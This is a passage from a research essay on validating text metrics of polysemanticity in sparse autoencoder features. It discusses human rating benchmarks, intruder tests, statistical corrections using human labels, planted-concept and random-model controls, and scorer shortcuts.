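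Labels with the same meaning also have to be merged before counting. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) counts identical machine-written texts, ignoring capitalization and spacing, and states that this does not measure whether texts mean the same thing. This method wouldn't merge "superhero" with "super-hero", which are separate tags for the same feature in *From Knots to Knobs* (2026), a paper on recommender systems. Even McCann's human labels include "promotes plural verbs", "predicts plural verbs" and "promotes plural verb forms", which cover 41 features and probably mean the same thing. Merging these three would lower the resolution only from 6.65 to about 6.56 bits, but machine-written labels probably contain many more paraphrases.

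An embedding model can find paraphrases, but the researcher has to choose how similar two labels must be to count as one. A threshold of 0.8 would have merged many of the unrelated descriptions of the Apertus feature, whose average similarity was 0.81. A language model can group the labels instead, but the prompt can determine the count. The prompt in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) requires a preset number of groups. That suits the paper's purpose, but a researcher who used the same prompt to count distinct meanings would be choosing the answer in advance. A researcher could check either method on pairs of labels that people have judged to be the same or different, and then report the count at several thresholds. If one dictionary has more distinct labels at 0.85 and the other has more at 0.95, the ranking depends on how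 finely the researcher separates meanings.

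## Comparing text metrics with human judgement

The arguments for word counts, concept counts and label similarity all lack an independent judgment of how many unrelated things each feature responds to. People can make that judgment by reading the passages that activate a feature. If they judge a set of features under a fixed protocol, researchers can use the results as a human benchmark and compare any text metric with it.

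### What a human benchmark contains

Raters need a written definition of polysemanticity. Under the behavioral definition, they would decide whether a feature's activating passages fall into two or more groups that no single concept covers. The instructions must also settle predictable disputes, such as whether tennis courts and courts of law count as one concept, and whether "things people buy" is too broad to count as a concept. Otherwise, two careful raters can see the same pattern in a feature and classify it differently.

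The raters should read passages with the activating tokens marked, and they should not see the explainer's description or the metric's score. A rater who has just read the label "Mentions of Los Angeles" may skim past a passage about Socrates. The passages should cover the full range of activation strengths, because those with the strongest activations may all share one meaning.

The features have to cover the range researchers will use the metric on, including rare features, every layer, and high, medium and low scores. A benchmark of obvious cases would make almost any metric look good.

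Several people should judge each feature independently. With only one rater, nobody can tell an unclear feature from a careless judgment. The usual measure of agreement is a kappa statistic:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each call 20% of features polysemantic. If each picked that 20% at random, they would still agree on 68% of all features (0.2² + 0.8²). If they actually agree on 84%, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68)/0.32, or 0.5. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

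Part of the benchmark has to stay unused until the metric and its prompt are final. Pangakis, Wolken and Fasching (2023), in *Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation*, recommend this to social scientists who label texts with language models. In their workflow, at least two experts and the model label the same texts using the same written instructions. The researchers use part of the texts to revise the instructions and the rest to measure performance. Pangakis and colleagues suggest 250 to 1,250 randomly chosen texts, and more if the category is very rare.

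To test the workflow, they had GPT-4 repeat 27 labeling tasks from published articles. Its median accuracy was 0.85, but on nine tasks it missed more than half of the true cases or was wrong about more than half of the cases it flagged. Accuracy can hide such failures. If 20% of features are polysemantic, a program that labels every feature monosemantic has an accuracy of 0.80 and never finds a polysemantic one. GPT-4 is now an old model, but its performance also varied widely between tasks on the same texts. A good result for one text metric on one kind of feature is therefore weak evidence about other metrics and features.

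This is a manageable amount of work. If three raters each read 40 passages for each of 400 features, they would read 48,000 passages in total. At five seconds per passage, that takes about 67 hours, plus time to think about the groups.

### Finding the passage that doesn't belong

Some human tests measure how well people do a task instead of collecting their opinions about meaning. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced one for topic models. People saw the five most probable words of a topic and one intruder, a word that was improbable in that topic but common in another, and had to pick out the intruder. Most people would pick "apple" from "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow". If the topic's words have nothing in common, people can only guess, and they will be right about one time in six.

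"Reading Tea Leaves: How Humans Interpret Topic Models" compared three kinds of topic model on articles from the *New York Times* and Wikipedia, with 50, 100 and 150 topics. Eight people did each set of tests. Researchers had usually ranked topic models by held-out likelihood, the probability a model assigns to documents outside its training data. The correlated topic model had the highest likelihood in three of the six comparisons and was best at ranking the words of new documents in five. Yet its topics generally did worst in the human tests, and models with higher likelihood tended to have topics that made less sense to people.

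The choice of intruders may explain part of this result. Chang and colleagues point out that the correlated topic model looks for topics that occur together, so an intruder from a related topic may have been too hard to spot. Tests on features can have the same problem, since a passage about basketball is harder to spot among passages about tennis than a passage about chemistry would be.

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, adapted the test to SAE features. A rater sees five passages of 32 tokens. Four activate the feature, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one. Markers surround the activating tokens in the four passages and a similar number of random tokens in the intruder. Random guessing finds the intruder 20% of the time. Nobody writes a description, so the result doesn't depend on an explainer's wording.

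The two researchers did the human tests themselves, on 105 features of SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. They found the intruder 64% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the activating passages came from the strongest activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the same tests, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human scores. On 40 features that two people rated, their scores had a correlation of 0.87. But each person did only three to five tests per feature, so a score could take only four to six values. The human scores correlated more strongly with fuzzing scores (0.77) than with detection scores (0.48).

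An advantage of this design is that the recorded activations determine the right answer, so nobody has to treat the raters' opinions as the truth. But it measures how easily people recognize what activates a feature, not how many meanings the feature has. Suppose a feature has two clear, equally common meanings, and a rater looks for the passage that shares its subject with no other. Half the time, the activating passages split three to one, so two passages have no partner and the rater must guess between them. In all other cases, only the intruder has no partner. The rater would succeed 75% of the time, well above the average of 64%, even though the feature is plainly polysemantic. With five equally common meanings, the success rate would fall to about 40%, but a feature with one vague meaning could also score 40%.

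The sampling can even hide a second meaning completely, because the four activating passages in a test all come from the same tenth of the feature's activations, ranked by strength. If the invented feature activates strongly on Los Angeles and weakly on Socrates, each test will contain activating passages about only one of them, and the rater will easily find the intruder.

Paulo and Belrose also tried a variant that could expose this, in which all five passages activate the feature but one comes from a different tenth than the others. Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one out 51% of the time when it came from the weakest tenth and the other four came from the strongest. If most features had one meaning and were simply on or off, the rate should have been close to 20%. But this doesn't prove that the features are polysemantic, because a feature that tracks the intensity of one thing, such as anger,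 would have the same effect.

### Six features and one rater

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* checks a text metric for polysemanticity directly against human judgement. One co-author rated six features. For each feature, the co-author saw the same five clusters of passages as the explainer, but not the explainer's descriptions, and described each cluster. The co-author then scored the feature on an 11-point scale from 0 (polysemantic) to 1 (monosemantic). The paper reports a high correlation between these ratings and PRISM's similarity scores but gives no coefficient.

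Hiding the explainer's descriptions was a good precaution, but six cases can't establish much, however high the correlation was. If it was 0.80, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from −0.03 to 0.98, which includes zero. If it was 0.90, the interval runs from 0.33 to 0.99. With 60 features, about as many as the researchers described in each model, the interval for a correlation of 0.80 would be 0.69 to 0.88.

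These intervals assume the features are a random sample. The paper shows two of the six in detail, one that responds to a wide mixture of subjects and one that responds to units of time. If the others were equally clear cases, the correlation would be higher than for typical features.

The rater also depended on PRISM's own clustering of the passages, and so had little chance to notice that PRISM had divided one meaning among several clusters. One of PRISM's features may respond simply to the letters "ib", and a person who reads one cluster about IBM and another about cystic fibrosis could easily miss this, as the explainer did. A stronger test would give raters the passages in random order and have them do the sorting.

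A rater and an automated method can also give a feature similar scores but describe it differently. The rater and PRISM both scored one GPT-2 XL neuron as polysemantic, but the rater's descriptions mentioned separation and encryption, while PRISM's mentioned recollection and personal experiences. The researchers used only one rater, so they could not check whether two people would differ as much.

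The PRISM researchers call for rigorous protocols for human evaluation and shared benchmarks. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), who ran large online experiments on neurons and dictionary features, say direct human comparisons of the two are limited.

### How much raters disagree

Online workers can judge far more cases than one co-author, but they make mistakes. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that workers were wrong about 13% of the time when judging whether images showed clear concepts such as "lizard". At that error rate, wrong marks far outnumber correct ones when a concept is rare. If 50 of 50,000 images show the concept, workers will correctly mark about 44 images and wrongly mark about 6,500.

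Majority voting doesn't fully solve this, so they combine the ratings using Bayes' rule, which accounts for how rare the concept is. Suppose a concept appears in 1% of images and each rater errs independently 13% of the time. If two out of three raters mark an image, a majority vote would accept it, but the probability that it shows the concept is only about 6%. If all three mark it, the probability is 75%. The same problem would arise in a benchmark that has to find a rare type of feature.

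The final version of *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) compares five automated methods for describing neurons in two image classifiers. Each method described 100 neurons per classifier, giving 1,000 descriptions. Workers saw a description with 15 images at a time and selected the images that fitted it. Three workers judged each of 180 images per description. The images included some that activated the neuron less strongly, since a description can fit the images with the strongest activations and be wrong about the rest.

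A description's score was the correlation between the workers' judgments and the neuron's activations. Even the best method averaged about 0.2. It was a version of Oikarinen and Weng's earlier method, limited to one concept per neuron. They were therefore testing their own method, but it came first under every way of combining the ratings.

Agreement among the workers was low. Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.27 for one classifier and 0.19 for the other. In a trial with clear concepts, it was 0.40 for workers and 0.77 for three of the researchers, which suggests that careful raters agree much more. Some of the disagreement came from the descriptions, a few of which read "Undetermined Selectivity".

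Deciding whether a feature is polysemantic is harder than deciding whether a picture shows a lizard, so a benchmark for text metrics probably needs trained raters. Adding more untrained raters reduces random errors but not the errors they share. For example, if none of them knows the word "basidia", they may all miss what passages about fungi have in common.

### How labeling errors change conclusions

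Researchers usually want labels to test a claim, such as that features in early layers are more polysemantic than features in late ones. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often labels from language models lead to wrong conclusions. They had 18 models repeat 37 labeling tasks from published social science, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, for example that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They ran each test on both the human labels and the models' labels and compared the results.

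The best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time, and the smallest models about half the time. These figures average the error rates for hypotheses where the human labels showed a difference and those where they didn't. With GPT-4o's labels, 26% of the null results became significant, and 36% of the significant results disappeared or changed direction. Even when GPT-4o's labels gave a significant difference in the right direction, the size of that difference was off by about 40% on average.

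Even accurate labels sometimes led to wrong conclusions. On one task, some labels with an F1 score of 0.93, where 1 is perfect, did so half the time. The freedom to choose a model and prompt increases the risk. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. Baumann and colleagues call such errors "LLM hacking", by analogy with p-hacking, whether they are deliberate or accidental.

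The 31% is not an estimate of how many published findings are wrong. The human labels are a sample too, so a result that barely misses significance can become significant when a few labels change. Newer models probably also make fewer errors than those in the study.

But errors that differ between groups also affect text metrics, and more data doesn't remove them. In the earlier example of two equally polysemantic layers, the explainer's omissions created a false difference of 8 percentage points (18% against 10%). With 5,000 features per layer, that difference is almost 12 standard errors, so a researcher would report it confidently.

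A small number of human labels can protect against this. Baumann and colleagues found a false positive rate of around 10% with 100 human labels alone, compared with 30% to 40% when they added many model labels without correcting for errors. Statistical corrections also reduced false positives, but could increase the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points.

### Correcting a percentage with 400 human labels

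The simplest correction adjusts a percentage. Suppose that a researcher applies a text metric to 10,000 features and classifies 30% of them as polysemantic. Trained raters then judge 400 features, chosen at random. If we count each judgment as 1 for polysemantic and 0 for monosemantic, the human judgments average 8 percentage points lower than the metric's on these 400. The corrected estimate is

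corrected share = metric's share of all features + average of (human − metric) in the sample

which is 30% − 8%, or 22%. The table shows one set of results that would give these numbers.

| | Humans: polysemantic | Humans: monosemantic | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Metric: polysemantic | 64 | 56 | 120 |
| Metric: monosemantic | 24 | 256 | 280 |
| Total | 88 | 312 | 400 |

The humans and the metric disagree on 80 of the 400 features, or 20%. The human label minus the metric's label is −1 for 56 features, +1 for 24 and 0 for the rest, with a mean of −0.08 and a variance of 0.20 − 0.08², or about 0.194. The standard error of the corrected estimate is √(0.194/400), or 2.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 26%, well below the original 30%.

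In this case the metric doesn't make the estimate more precise. The human labels alone also give 88/400, or 22%, with a slightly smaller standard error of 2.1 points. The correction is more useful when the metric agrees with people more often. If they disagreed on 10% of features instead of 20%, the corrected estimate's standard error would be 1.5 points.

A more flexible version gives the metric only partial weight:

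estimate = human share in the sample + λ × (metric's share of all features − metric's share of the sample)

Setting λ to 0 uses only the human labels, and setting it to 1 gives the simple correction. For the numbers in the table, the best value is about 0.45, which lowers the standard error to 1.8 points. Confidence-driven inference, one of the methods Baumann and colleagues tested, learns such a weight from the data.

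The correction improves the average but not the individual labels. People agree with the metric on only 64 (53%) of the 120 sampled features that it classifies as polysemantic, so a single feature with that label is only slightly more likely than not to be polysemantic by human judgement.

The correction is valid only if the researcher knows each feature's chance of entering the sample, so it can't fix a sample of features chosen because they looked interesting. The chances don't have to be equal. To see more polysemantic features, a researcher could choose 200 at random from the 3,000 that the metric classifies as polysemantic and 200 from the other 7,000. At the rates in the table, people would call about 31% of these 400 polysemantic, and weighting the two groups by 0.3 and 0.7 would bring the estimate back to 22%.

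The sample also has to represent the features in the claim. If the 10,000 features leave out those that activated too rarely to get a description, the 22% doesn't apply to the whole dictionary. The researcher must choose the metric and any similarity threshold before looking at the human labels. If the researcher adjusts the threshold until it fits the 400 labelled features, the error measured on them would understate the error on the other 9,600.

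A comparison needs a separate correction for each group. Suppose the metric gives 30% in both an early and a late layer, but people's judgments are 2 points lower in the early layer and 14 points lower in the late one. The corrected shares are 28% and 16%, and applying the average correction of 8 points to both layers would hide the difference. With 200 human-labeled features in each layer, the standard error of the difference is about 4.4 points, which is small enough to detect this 12-point difference but not a 5-point one.

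The formula also treats the human labels as correct. If raters mislabelled a random 13% of features, the error rate of the online workers on images, a true share of 12% would appear as 22%, because there are many more monosemantic features to mislabel. If three such raters made independent errors, their majority vote would be wrong on about 5% of features, and a measured share of 22% would mean a true share of about 19%. The standard error of 2.2 points doesn't include this uncertainty.

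### Concepts that people lack

Human raters may be the wrong standard if language models have concepts that people lack. A feature might follow a single pattern that people don't recognize, so they would see unrelated passages and call the feature polysemantic. Using their ratings to correct an estimate could then make a correct estimate worse. The image classifier's unit for vertical rails was a milder case, because people have that concept and only the list of labels lacked it.

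Given this objection, the 22% estimates only the share of features that people would judge polysemantic, using a particular definition, body of text and level of detail. That is the relevant figure for judging whether people can learn what a feature responds to from a short description, but it does not estimate how many separate patterns the model represents internally.

Text metrics have this problem too. Explainers learned to write from human text, and they have to use existing words to describe a pattern that has no name. They would probably write a list of examples or a vague phrase, and a program that counts concepts would count the listed examples.

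If language models often see patterns in activating passages that people can't, they should do better than people at finding intruders. Paulo and Belrose found that people mostly did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and concluded that the model was not finding convoluted patterns that people miss. But they tested only 105 features of a very small model, and today's models might find patterns that Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed. Repeating the tests with a current model would be worthwhile, and features on which it reliably beats trained people would be good candidates for alien concepts.

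Raters can also be allowed to answer "unclear". Suppose they call 22% of features polysemantic, 68% monosemantic and 10% unclear. If each unclear feature could be either, the share of polysemantic features is between 22% and 32%, before allowing for sampling error. This range doesn't account for features that raters confidently misjudge.

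## Tests against known answers and negative controls

Human judgments are expensive and depend on where raters draw the line between one concept and two. A researcher can avoid both problems by building units with a chosen number of concepts and checking whether a text metric recovers that number. In a negative control, the researcher removes whatever the metric should be measuring. If the result stays the same, the metric was measuring something else.

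### Planting the answer

The ingredients are features that each have one clear concept, such as one for tennis and one for tax law. After dividing each feature's activations by their maximum, so that neither feature dominates, the researcher defines an artificial unit by

u(x) = max(f₁(x), f₂(x))

Merging a feature for tennis with a feature for tax law gives a unit that activates on either topic and on nothing else. Merging three features gives a unit with three concepts. The researcher then selects passages for the merged unit, has an explainer describe it and computes the text metric, just as for a real feature.

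Taking the minimum instead of the maximum gives a specific unit. If one feature is active throughout newspaper reports and the other on tennis, their minimum is active only on tennis in newspaper reports, which is one concept with an extra condition. With *K* concepts and *Q* extra conditions, the researcher can fit

metric ≈ c₀ + c₁K + c₂Q

A good measure of polysemanticity has a clearly positive c₁ and a c₂ near zero. In the earlier model of description length, each concept added four words and each qualifier added three, so word count would have c₁ = 4 and c₂ = 3 and fail the test. Another useful check is to merge two features for the same concept, which shouldn't change the metric.

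Some of the mixtures should have unequal proportions. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (Foote, 2024) shows a neuron in GPT-2 small whose main behavior outnumbers a second one almost 50 to 1 among its strongly activating examples. At that ratio, 40 passages drawn at random would miss the second behavior 45% of the time. A metric can therefore pass with equal mixtures and still fail on many real features. Planted units are also easier than real features because the researcher chose ingredients that are simple to describe. Failing on them is therefore strong evidence against a metric, while passing is weaker evidence for it.

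Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) came close to this design in *FIND*, a benchmark of more than 2,000 functions with known behavior. Sixty functions respond to either of two concepts, such as "time and duration" or "winter sports". A language model, Vicuna-13B, stands in for the neuron and returns the probability that a given word fits. On single-concept functions, its output averaged 0.85 for words that people associated with the concept and 0.08 for words associated with other concepts.

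GPT-4 then tried to work out what each function responds to. Its success rate on the functions for concepts was 0.56 when it chose all the test words itself and 0.89 when it was also given some example words. These scores measure how accurately a second model, after reading the description, picks which of three words fits it. A description that names only one of two concepts can still do quite well on this test. If half the correct words come from the missing concept, the second model can get all the others right and guess a third of these, for a total of 67%. The paper marks a description as a failure only below 33%.

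Schwettmann and colleagues also told GPT-4 that a function might respond to more than one concept, and asked it to describe all of them. The explainer prompts discussed earlier ask for a single pattern, so they would probably reveal fewer of the planted concepts. Still, the transcripts are public, so somebody could count the concepts listed for one-concept and two-concept functions without running new experiments.

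### Synthetic dictionaries

Other researchers plant concepts one step earlier, in the activations they train an SAE on. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) gave 3,200 concepts random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation vector by combining about 20 of those directions. In the more realistic version, where some concepts were far more common than others, all four SAE designs they tried explained about 71% of the variance in the vectors, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the concepts, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest activations for each input, recovered 43%.

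A dictionary can have low recovery without being polysemantic. Recovery depends on the nearest feature to each concept, while P, the geometric measure of polysemanticity, depends on the nearest concept to each feature. If a dictionary's features all pointed along the same 250 concepts, it would recover 8% of the 3,200 and have a P of 0. Mencattini and colleagues object to existing scores on synthetic data for this reason, including the one in SynthSAEBench, a 2026 benchmark. A feature can also match a concept well and still be impure. In the setting with equally common concepts, Korznikov and colleagues report matches above a cosine of 0.8, but a feature at exactly 0.8 would contribute 1 − 0.8², or 0.36, to P.

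An explainer can't describe these dictionaries, because the vectors don't come from text. To test a text metric, a researcher would have to attach passages to the concepts. For example, the researcher could write sentences about tennis, tax law or both, and build each vector from the concepts in its sentence. The explainer could then use the sentences as input, and the researcher would know both P and the number of concepts behind each feature.

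### Measures that don't use descriptions

Campbell and Fiske advised comparing methods that are as different as possible. A measure computed from a model's weights and activations doesn't use an explainer, so its agreement with a text metric can't come from the explainer's tendencies.

Foote proposed an early measure of this kind. A neuron computes its activation by multiplying each entry of an incoming vector **h** by a weight and adding up the products. The neuron embedding is the list of products before the addition:

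e(x) = h(x) ⊙ w

Here ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. For example, a neuron might have weights (2, 2, 0), with a passage about Los Angeles giving the vector (3, 0, 5) and one about Socrates giving (0, 3, 5). The two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.74, mostly because of the third entry, which has a weight of 0. Multiplying each vector by the weights gives the embeddings (6, 0, 0) and (0, 6, 0). Both add up to 6, so the neuron activates equally on the two passages, but the embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0, which makes the two triggers easy to separate. PRISM, by contrast, clusters excerpts by their overall content, including content that doesn't affect the neuron's activation.

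In GPT-2 small, this worked better than clustering the incoming vectors themselves. The median distance within clusters fell from 0.31 to 0.21, and the median distance between clusters rose from 0.63 to 0.73. Foote suggests using the number of clusters or the average distance between examples as a measure of polysemanticity. The number of clusters depends on a cutoff for merging them, and the examples all reached at least 75% of the neuron's maximum activation, so meanings that activate the neuron less strongly are left out.

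Another problem with the embedding is that rotating the coordinates of both vectors can change it completely while leaving every activation unchanged. If we rotate the first two coordinates in the example by 45 degrees, the weights become (2.83, 0, 0) and both embeddings become (6, 0, 0). Their similarity is 1, so the same neuron now looks monosemantic. The measure is therefore only as meaningful as the coordinates the model happens to use for its vectors.

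*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes a measure for image models. It divides a unit's example images into two clusters, adds up the image embeddings in each and measures how much the two sums differ in direction. Unlike PRISM's score, the result is about the same whether a second concept takes up a fifth or two fifths of the examples, provided the clusters separate the concepts correctly. However, the measure always uses two clusters, even when a unit has three concepts.

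Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, tested SAEs on words with several senses. Their dataset has 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "space". The word has the same sense in both sentences in half the pairs, and different senses in the other half, such as outer space and a gap between teeth. They checked whether the most active SAE feature on the word was the same in both sentences, as it ideally would be in all of the same-sense pairs and none of the others.

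Minegishi and colleagues report specificity, the share of different-sense pairs in which the SAE's most active feature changes. An SAE that activates at random would score almost perfectly, because two random choices from 24,576 features, the default dictionary size here, almost never coincide. It would also change features on nearly every same-sense pair, so it would be right only about half the time overall. Minegishi and colleagues therefore warn against relying on specificity alone. But their evidence that deeper layers distinguish senses better is a rise in specificity from around the sixth layer, and features that respond less consistently could produce the same rise.

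A text metric for polysemanticity should be higher for features that remain the most active across two senses of a word than for features that distinguish the two senses. This holds only if the researcher doesn't count a word form as a concept.

Zhang and Wang's dominance-aware method, DAME, is sometimes closer to an ordinary accuracy score. They rank features by each feature's average share of the total activation, divide them into quarters and sample from each quarter. A judge model then reads a feature's description and three passages with low, medium and high activation, and tries to order the passages by activation. Random guessing succeeds one time in six. The judge averaged 61.8% on the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% on the others.

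The method guarantees that every question includes strong and weak activations, which matters for rare features, but it still depends on an explainer and a judge. A description can score well even if it misses one of a feature's meanings. For example, the passage with the highest activation might mention Los Angeles, the medium one Socrates, and the lowest neither. A judge given the description "Mentions of Los Angeles" will rank the first passage highest and guess the order of the other two, getting the full order right half the time.

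Zhang and Wang repeated the comparison without a judge on 210 synthetic SAEs whose concepts they knew. They measured the extent to which each feature's activations fall within a single concept, and the most dominant features again did worse. This measure needs neither descriptions nor raters, so it would be a good standard for testing a text metric, but the synthetic concepts would first need passages attached.

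### An audit based on a theorem

Mencattini and colleagues proposed two consistency tests for measures of polysemanticity in real SAEs, where P cannot be computed. Both are based on their proof that monosemantic features can make an SAE either less accurate or less efficient. For each SAE *i* in a collection, *Rᵢ* is the average number of active features, *Dᵢ* is the reconstruction error and *P̂ᵢ* is the candidate measure, with higher values meaning more polysemantic.

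One test looks at pairs in which SAE *i* is at least as good as SAE *j* on both counts and better on one, so that Rᵢ ≤ Rⱼ and Dᵢ ≤ Dⱼ. The tests expect *i* to be the more polysemantic of the two, because it works under tighter limits. The violation rate is the share of such pairs in which the measure orders them the other way:

V = (pairs with P̂ᵢ < P̂ⱼ) / (all such pairs)

A faithful measure should have a V of 0, and random numbers should give about 0.5. The other test adds each SAE's ranks for R and D and correlates the sum with the measure across the whole collection:

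ρ = −Spearman(rank Rᵢ + rank Dᵢ, P̂ᵢ)

A faithful measure should score close to 1 here. Mencattini and colleagues applied both tests to nine existing measures on public SAEs for Gemma. The table shows four of these measures for two SAE designs. AutoInterp measures the accuracy of model-written descriptions. Absorption is when a general feature fails to activate on special cases, and splitting is when a concept is divided among several features. Sparse probing tests how well a few features can identify a labeled concept.

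| Measure | V, TopK | ρ, TopK | V, ReLU | ρ, ReLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoInterp | 0.89 | −0.68 | 0.99 | −0.63 |
| Absorption | 0.48 | +0.18 | 0.77 | −0.23 |
| Splitting | 0.44 | +0.21 | 0.41 | −0.11 |
| Sparse probing | 0.35 | +0.19 | 0.71 | −0.30 |

None of the nine measures passed both tests convincingly. AutoInterp did worst. Sparse probing had the lowest violation rate on TopK SAEs but failed on ReLU SAEs.

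I don't think the theorem supports these tests, though. It concerns the lowest polysemanticity achievable under given limits on R and D, which can't rise when the limits loosen because every SAE that met the old limits also meets the new ones. The same is true of the lowest value of any number we could assign to an SAE, even one unrelated to polysemanticity. We therefore can't use the theorem to distinguish a faithful measure from a useless one, or to predict how two particular SAEs should compare.

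Suppose SAE A has 40 active features, an error of 0.10 and a true P of 0.1, while SAE B has 60 active features, an error of 0.15 and a true P of 0.3. A is better on all three, perhaps because it has a larger dictionary or trained for longer. The theorem allows this, but the pair counts as a violation even when the measure is P itself.

If two SAEs both have the lowest error possible for their number of active features, the one with fewer active features normally has the higher error, so the test excludes the pair. Every pair in the test therefore contains at least one SAE whose error is higher than the lowest possible for its number of active features. To compare the two, we have to assume that trained SAEs follow the same trend as the best possible ones. There is no general reason why they should, because training doesn't minimize polysemanticity.

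The stronger theorem by Mencattini and colleagues, on the extra active features that monosemantic SAEs need, applies to individual SAEs only when comparing the best possible SAE with a perfectly monosemantic one, so it can't be used to rank two imperfect SAEs.

The assumption is easy to check on synthetic data. Mencattini and colleagues trained many small SAEs on 20 known concepts, so they could compute V and ρ for the true P. If the true P had a violation rate of 0.3 on this data, a rate of 0.35 for sparse probing would be excellent. They describe their results as evidence of misalignment and do not claim to measure interpretability directly.

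The AutoInterp result still shows that SAEs using fewer features and making smaller errors nearly always had more accurate descriptions. These SAEs might be less polysemantic, or their features might just be easier to describe. AutoInterp is an accuracy score, so its violation rate of 0.89 is not evidence about word counts, concept counts or similarity between labels.

### Random models and random dictionaries

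In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of the same models with random weights. For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features and scored the descriptions by fuzzing.

The scores for trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions did noticeably worse in the smallest. A separate control gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, and it scored close to chance. This suggests that the scores depend mainly on each word having a consistent vector, which a random model provides without having learned anything.

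The features did differ between trained and random models. Heap and colleagues computed the entropy of each feature's activation over tokens, using the label entropy formula with the share of the feature's total activation that falls on each token. A feature that activates on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that activates equally on eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained models entropy rose with depth, while in random models it tended to be lower and didn't rise, so the random models' features mostly respond to one or a few tokens. However, entropy doesn't measure polysemanticity. A feature with 90% of its activation on "Angeles" and 10% on "Socrates" has 0.47 bits, while a feature spread evenly over 64 plural nouns has 6 bits.

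A feature that responds only to the word "however" has a short, accurate description with one concept in it. Word counts and concept counts would therefore probably make a random model look *more* monosemantic than a trained one. That could be correct by the behavioral definition, but it means that a low count is no evidence that training gave the model clean concepts. To claim that, a researcher has to compute the same metric for a random copy of the model and report the difference.

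Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomized parts of the SAE. In one version, the features' directions stayed at their random starting values throughout training. In another, the directions could move, but only within a cosine of 0.8 of where they started. A third version fixed the weights that determine when each feature activates. On Gemma 2 2B, these restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for the accuracy of their descriptions, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and were also close on sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72). A cosine of 0.8 leaves room for learning, so the second version is not a purely random dictionary. Even so, a score of 0.87 can't show that an SAE has found the model's own concepts when training could barely change its directions.

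### Scores that ignore the description

Chen's December 2026 paper tests whether an accuracy score depends on the description at all. On Neuronpedia's fuzzing tests, the rule that only counts marks beat the language models because of a small mismatch in how the code marks passages. In an activating passage, the code marks only tokens that reach at least 30% of that passage's maximum activation. In a non-activating passage, it marks random tokens, as many as the average number of active tokens in an activating passage, counting even weakly active ones. Activating passages therefore get an average of 1.9 marks and non-activating passages get 3.6.

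Without the mark count for the non-activating passages, the rule still reached 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models. The simulation tests contain a different cue, the position of the strongest activation. It falls on the middle token in 91% of the activating passages, so predicting 1 there and 0 everywhere else gives an average correlation of 0.73.

Chen proposes a standard with two conditions. If S is the best score that any such rule achieves on the same items, a score is evidence about a description only when

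score(real description) > S and score(shuffled description) ≤ S

The Neuronpedia scores fail the first condition. However, on ordinary passages cut at random points, shuffling the descriptions reduced the scorer's correlation almost to zero, so the scorer was clearly using the descriptions there. A scorer can also fail the standard without having used a shortcut. The two language models that Chen examined didn't seem to follow the count of marks, but their scores couldn't prove that they had used the descriptions.

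In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested for a different fault: scores that barely change when the description gets worse. In one test, they randomly removed half of a correct concept's labels to imitate a description that is too narrow. In the other, they added as many wrong labels as there were correct ones to imitate a description that is too broad. A good score should fall in both tests.

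If a concept is present in 1% of inputs and a feature activates on exactly those inputs, removing half the concept's labels lowers balanced accuracy from 1 to 0.75. If the number of labels is doubled instead, the description still accepts every activating input and wrongly accepts only one in 99 of the others, so balanced accuracy falls only to 0.995. F1, which combines precision (the share of accepted inputs that activate the feature) and recall (the share of activating inputs that the description accepts), falls to 0.67 in both cases. Only five of 18 scores passed both tests: F1, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, the overlap score that Mu and Andreas used, and the area under the precision-recall curve. Pearson correlation failed when half the test inputs were the ones with the strongest activations, a common way of choosing test inputs.

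### Matching controls for text metrics

Randomly shuffling the descriptions within a layer can't test a claim about the whole layer, because the average word count, the average concept count and the number of distinct labels don't depend on which description belongs to which feature. Shuffling can test only claims about individual features. For example, if the concept count correlates with people's ratings, that correlation should disappear after shuffling. To test a claim about a whole layer, the researcher has to change something before the descriptions are written.

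| Change | What a measure of polysemanticity should do |
| --- | --- |
| Merge features with unrelated concepts | Rise with the number of concepts |
| Merge features with the same concept | Stay the same |
| Require two features to be active at once | Stay the same |
| Give the explainer passages from many unrelated features | Rise to near its maximum |
| Reword the descriptions or change the prompt | Stay the same |
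| Randomize the model's weights | Change, if the claim is about what training achieved |

Similarity scores such as PRISM's should fall where a count should rise. The fourth control is especially useful for spotting umbrella labels. If an explainer reads 40 passages from 40 different features and writes "various nouns and phrases", the concept count is 1 when it should be very high.

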